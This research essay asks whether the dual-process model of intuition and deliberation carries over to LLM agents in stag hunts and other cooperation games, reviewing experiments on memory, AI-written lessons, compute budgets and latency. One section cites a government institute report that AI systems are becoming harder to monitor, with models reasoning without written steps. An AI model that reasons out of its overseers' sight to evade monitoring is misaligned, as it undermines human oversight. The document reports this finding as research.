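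## Where the two-process model of human thought does not fit AI agents

In simulations by Bilancini and colleagues, sorting agents by how they think made their intuitive choices more cooperative. Those agents follow the dual-process model of human thought. Language models can differ from them in what they remember, what they know about the game, who pays for their thinking and how alike they are before they play, and each difference changes what matching by compute could achieve.

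### Deliberation can teach intuition only through a shared memory

In the simulations, deliberation shapes intuition because both use the same memory of past rewards. Two separate language models share no such memory, so a slow reasoner can succeed at hunting stag a hundred times without changing how a fast one plays. The slow reasoner usually doesn't learn from its success either, because playing a game doesn't change a deployed model's weights.

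The closest match to a simulated agent would be a single model, still in training, that sometimes thinks before it answers and sometimes doesn't. Both modes use the same weights, so rewards the model earns after thinking can change what it does without thinking. In one variant of the simulation, deliberating agents also had to learn from rewards, remembering separately what each action had earned in each game. They soon learned the right choices, and the results were similar. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether rewards for hunting stag after thinking make a language model more likely to hunt stag without thinking.

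Once a model is deployed, its operator has to supply the memory. The operator can put a record of earlier play in the prompt, add written lessons, or train the model further.

### Longer histories can make agents less cooperative

*The Memory Curse* tests the first option. Copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. The models could see between zero and 80 past rounds. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. None of the games was a stag hunt, but the repeated prisoner's dilemma resembles one with very little risk, because the expected future was so long that a player lost little from being cheated once compared with the gains from lasting cooperation.

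In that game, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it was shown two past rounds and 20.6% when it was shown 80. Some other declines were much smaller. In a trust game, where two cooperators get 10 points each and two defectors get 4 each, Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell from 37.8% to 34.8%, yet the paper counts this among the 18. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma as long as it was shown at least one past round.

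The histories reduced cooperation because of what they contained. The researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with an invented record of mutual cooperation. In the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate then rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and GPT-OSS-20B's from 3.4% to 36.3%. A history in the prompt can therefore discourage cooperation much as a bad memory does in the simulations. But simulated memories fade quickly, while a prompt can keep a betrayal in full for 80 rounds. At a learning rate of 0.5, after ten newer rewards for the same action, an old reward makes up about 0.05% of the remembered value.

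Reasoning sometimes made the decline worse. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in every round of the trust game when told to give only its choice, but in 6.9% of rounds when told to reason first. Reasoning reduced its cooperation most in that game. Judging by the paper's payoffs for 80-round histories, models earned more without reasoning in 14 of the 28 combinations, more with it in 8, and the same in 6. Gemma-3-12B earned 6.32 points per round in the trust game with reasoning and 4.07 without it.

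*The Memory Curse* also includes a midpoint test of mixed pairs. Two copies of the same model played the trust game, one seeing two past rounds and the other seeing 80. The table gives cooperation rates.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Both see 80 | Midpoint | One sees 2, the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 16.1% | 13.8% |
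| Llama-4-Scout | 45.2% | 2.0% | 23.6% | 18.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1% | 6.1% | 29.1% | 22.5% |

All five mixed pairs fell below the midpoint, by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Each rate comes from only three runs, so the gap for any one model could be due to chance, but the direction is consistent. In every pair, the partner with the longer memory cooperated less. In the Llama-4-Scout pair, that partner cooperated 4.2% of the time and the other 32.3%.

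This comparison is better controlled than those between different companies' models, because both partners had the same weights and instruction to reason. But it varied memory, not compute, and the pattern didn't hold in a three-player public goods game. In that game, Llama-4-Scout groups cooperated about 90% of the time when one or two copies had long memories, and 82.6% of the time when all had short memories. A stag hunt experiment on compute should give both partners the same history, since a difference in memory could be mistaken for an effect of thinking time.

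### Lessons can spread the wrong habit

An operator can also have one model study past games and write advice for others. Madmoun and Lahlou tried this with the four open models from their stag hunt, but used a ten-round public goods game with punishment as the final game. Some groups played simpler games first. After each one, Claude Opus 4.1 analysed the results and wrote a short lesson, which the researchers added to the players' prompts. Another group played the same games but received only neutral advice, such as to consider its options carefully.

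| Preparation for the final game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Three games, neutral advice | 251.1 |
| None | 211.7 |
| One similar game, AI-written lesson | 199.0 |
| Three games in random order, AI-written lessons | 182.0 |
| Three games in a set order, AI-written lessons | 153.6 |

If all four players had kept their tokens and never punished anyone, each would have earned 200. The players who averaged 153.6 can only have lost the difference through punishment, since contributing raises the average payoff.

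In the lessons, players were told to expect defection. After a three-round game with four players, Claude concluded that "preemptive defection from round 1 is the dominant strategy". DeepSeek-V3 repeated this reasoning in the first round of the final game, which was longer and allowed punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou found similar pessimism in 62% of the reasoning they examined from players given AI-written lessons, and in less than 5% from players given neutral advice.

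The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret. Players given neutral advice, which contained nothing about the game, earned about 39 points more than players with no preparation. Unprepared players also averaged nearly 30 points less in the paper's separate test of messages (184) than in the table, apparently under the same rules, so something other than the lessons can shift the average. The gap of almost 100 points between AI-written lessons and neutral advice is harder to dismiss.

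The experiment shows that one model's analysis can change how other models play without any shared memory, but the effect can be the opposite of the one in the simulations. Simulated deliberation made intuition more cooperative because deliberating agents cooperated whenever it was in their interest. Claude's lesson came from a short game in which defection was in each player's interest, and players carried it into a game where cooperation could benefit them. In a stag hunt, a lesson from a few failed hunts could lead both partners to hunt hare. Madmoun and Lahlou didn't test lessons from a coordination game, which might have led players to trust each other.

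Further training can change a habit more thoroughly. *The Memory Curse* trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning that six models had written in a public goods game, chosen because they looked ahead to future rounds. When it could see 80 rounds, the trained model cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game, up from 34.8%, although none of the examples came from that game.

This resembles intuition learned from deliberation, except that other models did the deliberating and the trained model still reasoned before it chose. The model may also have learned to cooperate regardless of the history rather than to look ahead, since about 98% of the reasoning that passed the first selection ended in cooperation. That works well with its own copies, but a partner that hunts hare could exploit it.

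### A fast model can read the payoffs

In the simulations, mixed pairs could teach agents to defect because the intuitive partner, unable to recognise a one-shot game, sometimes cooperated in it.

A language model receives the same prompt, with the same payoffs, whether its thinking is on or off. If it understands the payoffs with thinking off, as the newer models mostly did in the harmony game at minimum effort, it can make the same choice as its slow partner. When their choices match, sorting has no effect. Even a fast agent that recognised the one-shot game only 90% of the time would fall into this trap a tenth as often as one that never recognised it.

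A model can still fall back on habits that ignore the game it is playing. If it follows a lesson from an earlier game without checking whether that lesson still applies, it behaves much like simulated intuition, however many tokens it writes.

Deliberation in the simulations is also more reliable than a slow model's reasoning, because it always identifies the game correctly. In *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), AI agents played the shooting game Doom. A fast model chose a command every half second, and a slower model that could reason about images stepped in when the fast one had low confidence or made no progress. The written description of the scene included whether a door was closed but not whether it was locked. When Bailo told the slow model that some doors need keys, it mistook ordinary doors for locked ones, and more reasoning could not have supplied the missing information.

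Agents in commercial use may have the same problem, since they have no table of payoffs. Suppose two coding agents must decide whether to rebuild a program together or make small separate repairs. The slow one may do better if it uses its extra compute to read the code or question its partner. If it only thinks longer about the same incomplete description, it may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

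### Somebody else sets the budget and pays for it

Thinking takes effort for the person doing it, and Bear and Rand's agents likewise give up some of their payoff to deliberate. A language model doesn't get tired or lose points in the game for thinking longer. A user, a developer or an automatic router decides how much it may think, and someone pays for the compute.

In one respect, Bilancini and colleagues' simulation fits AI agents better than it fits people. Its agents deliberate at a fixed rate, with nothing deducted from their payoffs for deliberating, because the researchers wanted to study the effects of thinking rather than its evolution. A developer who sets an effort level for a fleet of agents does something similar.

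The cost reappears when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a slow reasoner hunts stag 90% of the time and a fast one 50%, and the payoffs are the same as before. A company that pays for a slow reasoner then gets the following average payoffs, before compute costs.

| | Partner is fast | Partner is slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent is fast** | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| **Own agent is slow** | 2.05 | 3.53 |

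Choosing how much compute to buy is itself a stag hunt. Before paying for it, a company gains 0.28 points per game from reasoning if the other company also buys it, and loses 0.20 if the other doesn't. If reasoning costs more than 0.28 points per game, neither company will buy it, although both would be better off if they both bought it at any price below 1.28. The problem disappears when one owner runs both agents. The example holds only if reasoning makes agents more willing to hunt stag, which the experiments have not established.

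AI agents can also have more than two compute budgets, so dividing them into fast and slow can hide differences that matter for sorting, especially if stag hunting first rises and then falls as the budget grows. Suppose equal numbers of agents run at low, medium and high effort, and hunt stag 50%, 80% and 50% of the time. Sorting them into all three levels would raise the average payoff by 0.06 points per player. Sorting them into two groups, with medium and high effort both counted as slow, would raise it by only 0.015.

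An external budget can also stop a model before it has finished. Bailo gave two models 600 questions about which command to choose in Doom, with a limit of 4,000 reasoning tokens. Reasoning raised Qwen3.6's accuracy from 58% to 69%. It lowered Gemma 4's from 57% to 50%, because Gemma failed to answer 199 questions within the limit and Bailo counted those as wrong. Gemma was right on about 75% of the questions it did answer, though these might have been easier. Simulated deliberation always ends in a choice, but a real slow reasoner may run out of budget before it chooses and leave its partner to hunt the stag alone.

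Bailo's agents used the slow model when, for example, they had stopped moving or kept repeating a command, rather than on a fixed share of their turns. If both partners in a stag hunt followed such a rule, a failed hunt could trigger slow thinking in both, and they would then often think at the same time even if nobody had matched them by compute.

### When the game does not wait

In a one-off stag hunt, a fast reasoner can wait while its partner thinks, and the payoffs stay the same. But many shared tasks continue while an agent thinks. In Bailo's games, when an agent's slow model thought for 12 seconds, the agent kept following its previous command while enemies moved.

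*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how a time limit changes which model does best. It tested Qwen3 models of six sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in text adventure games and varied how long the game took to respond. In the game *Detective*, with no delay and 50 to 120 seconds to play, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14- and 32-billion ones because it could take more turns. When each game response took about 50 seconds, all sizes got a similar number of turns and the largest model did best in all four games. The smallest models did badly at any speed. The agents played alone and differed in size, not in reasoning effort, but the same trade-off between speed and quality applies to thinking time.

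Differences in speed can also be a reason to match agents by compute, one that the simulations leave out. Suppose a fast agent needs 2 seconds to decide and a slow one needs 12, and a hunt can start only when both partners have decided. If every hunt succeeds, two fast agents complete 60 hunts in two minutes and two slow ones complete 10. A mixed pair also completes 10, because the fast agent must wait for the slow one. This is far below 35, the average for the two matched pairs, even though both partners always hunt stag.

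The loss shrinks if the fast agent has something useful to do while it waits. If it could catch five hares worth 2 points each between hunts, the mixed pair would average 90 points per player, compared with a midpoint of 140. The loss shrinks much more if the hunt itself takes time. With an extra 50 seconds per hunt, a mixed pair would complete only about 9% fewer hunts than the midpoint. Matching by speed therefore matters most for agents that must act together many times in quick succession.

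A mismatch would matter less if models could adjust how long they think to meet a deadline, but Ma and colleagues found that the models they tested did this poorly. Given three quarters of its usual time, GPT-5.1 finished only 34% of a set of maths problems before the deadline. It had a tool for checking the time but used it on only 8% of the problems. Training can help models meet deadlines. On harder competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained to plan its time finished 53% within the limit, compared with 30% for Qwen3-8B. The models without this training all date from 2025, and newer ones may manage their time better.

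Whether an agent counts as fast also depends on how quickly the task requires decisions. Roitman puts a typical language model's decision time at 0.5 to 5 seconds and a specialised decision model's at 10 to 70 milliseconds. Two language models that seem well matched in a board game could both be too slow to work with a machine on a factory line.

### Models can think without writing it down

So far, a slow reasoner has meant one that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The length of that chain is becoming a worse measure of how much reasoning a model does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems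 that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

Comparing the payoffs of stag and hare takes a few lines of arithmetic. A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics without writing out the steps can probably do this arithmetic with its thinking turned off. The gap in understanding between fast and slow reasoners should therefore shrink as models improve. The first few reasoning steps had a large effect on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but this may not hold for current models.

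Written reasoning could still change a choice that the model already understood. The model might list past betrayals or write arguments for caution, and then choose more cautiously because of them. So if a model hunts stag less often with thinking on, that doesn't show that it analysed the game more deeply.

A model can also have a large reasoning budget and still reason shallowly. In the last round of one public goods game in *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B had been asked to reason and could see 80 past rounds. It wrote down what everyone had done in the previous round, then repeated its own choice. A person who did that would seem to be acting on habit. A researcher could run Zhang and Sarkar's games with thinking switched off to see how many steps a model takes without writing them down, instead of counting tokens.

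### Copies can match without learning

Simulated agents start to make similar choices only after similar experiences. Two copies of a language model can make similar choices in their first game because they have the same weights and often nearly the same prompt. This can create assortment by action without learning, at any depth of reasoning.

In a hypothetical population, half the agents are copies of a model that always hunts stag and half are copies of a model that always hunts hare. Half the copies of each model run at low effort and half at high effort, but effort doesn't affect their choices. Pairing agents at random gives an average of 2.25 points. Sorting them by effort before pairing also gives 2.25, because each group contains equal numbers of both models. Sorting them by model gives 3. If an experiment compared pairs of copies at the same effort setting with pairs of different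 models at different settings, researchers could mistakenly attribute the whole 0.75-point gain to compute.

Similarity of this kind may also have helped the same-family groups in Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt. But copies don't always make the same choice, because the models were run with some randomness, and partners in a repeated game can start to choose differently after one unlucky round.

The order of the options can also produce agreement that has nothing to do with strategy. Bailo found that a fast model called Strands Decider chose the first option in 65% of questions when the order was fixed. Suppose two copies had that bias in a stag hunt and otherwise chose at random. They would match 54.5% of the time if they saw the options in the same order, and 45.5% if they saw them in opposite orders. Experimenters should therefore vary the order separately for each partner.

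### A disputed theory and a useful metaphor

The two-process model is controversial even as an account of human thought. The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the features it uses to separate intuition from deliberation, such as speed, effort and awareness, need not go together and that many are matters of degree. A person can reach a complicated judgement quickly, or spend a long time defending a habit. Keren and Schul also argued that theorists had defined the two systems too loosely for experiments to test whether they exist.

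Their objection is stronger for language models. GPT-6 Astra can work through many steps without writing any of them down, so it is fast by one measure and deliberate by another. A model uses the same weights with thinking on or off. Researchers also disagree on the labels, since Roitman counts every language model as slow. Evidence that people hunt stag more often under time pressure is therefore little reason to expect the same of a model with thinking off.

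Engineers can still use the distinction to design agents without believing in two systems. A fast model can handle routine decisions and pass the difficult ones to a slower model. When Bailo's system sent the slow model the 30% of decisions about which the fast model was least confident, accuracy rose 13 percentage points more than when it sent a random 30%. About half of that gain came from the slow model's reasoning. The test used saved questions, and the slow model had time to finish.

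In live play, Bailo replaced the slow model's advice with a fixed command to explore. The agent still covered more of the map, although it died more often. Part of the apparent benefit of deliberation therefore came from interrupting a routine that wasn't working. Two agents stuck on hare might likewise need only an occasional instruction to try stag together, which a simple rule could give without extra reasoning.
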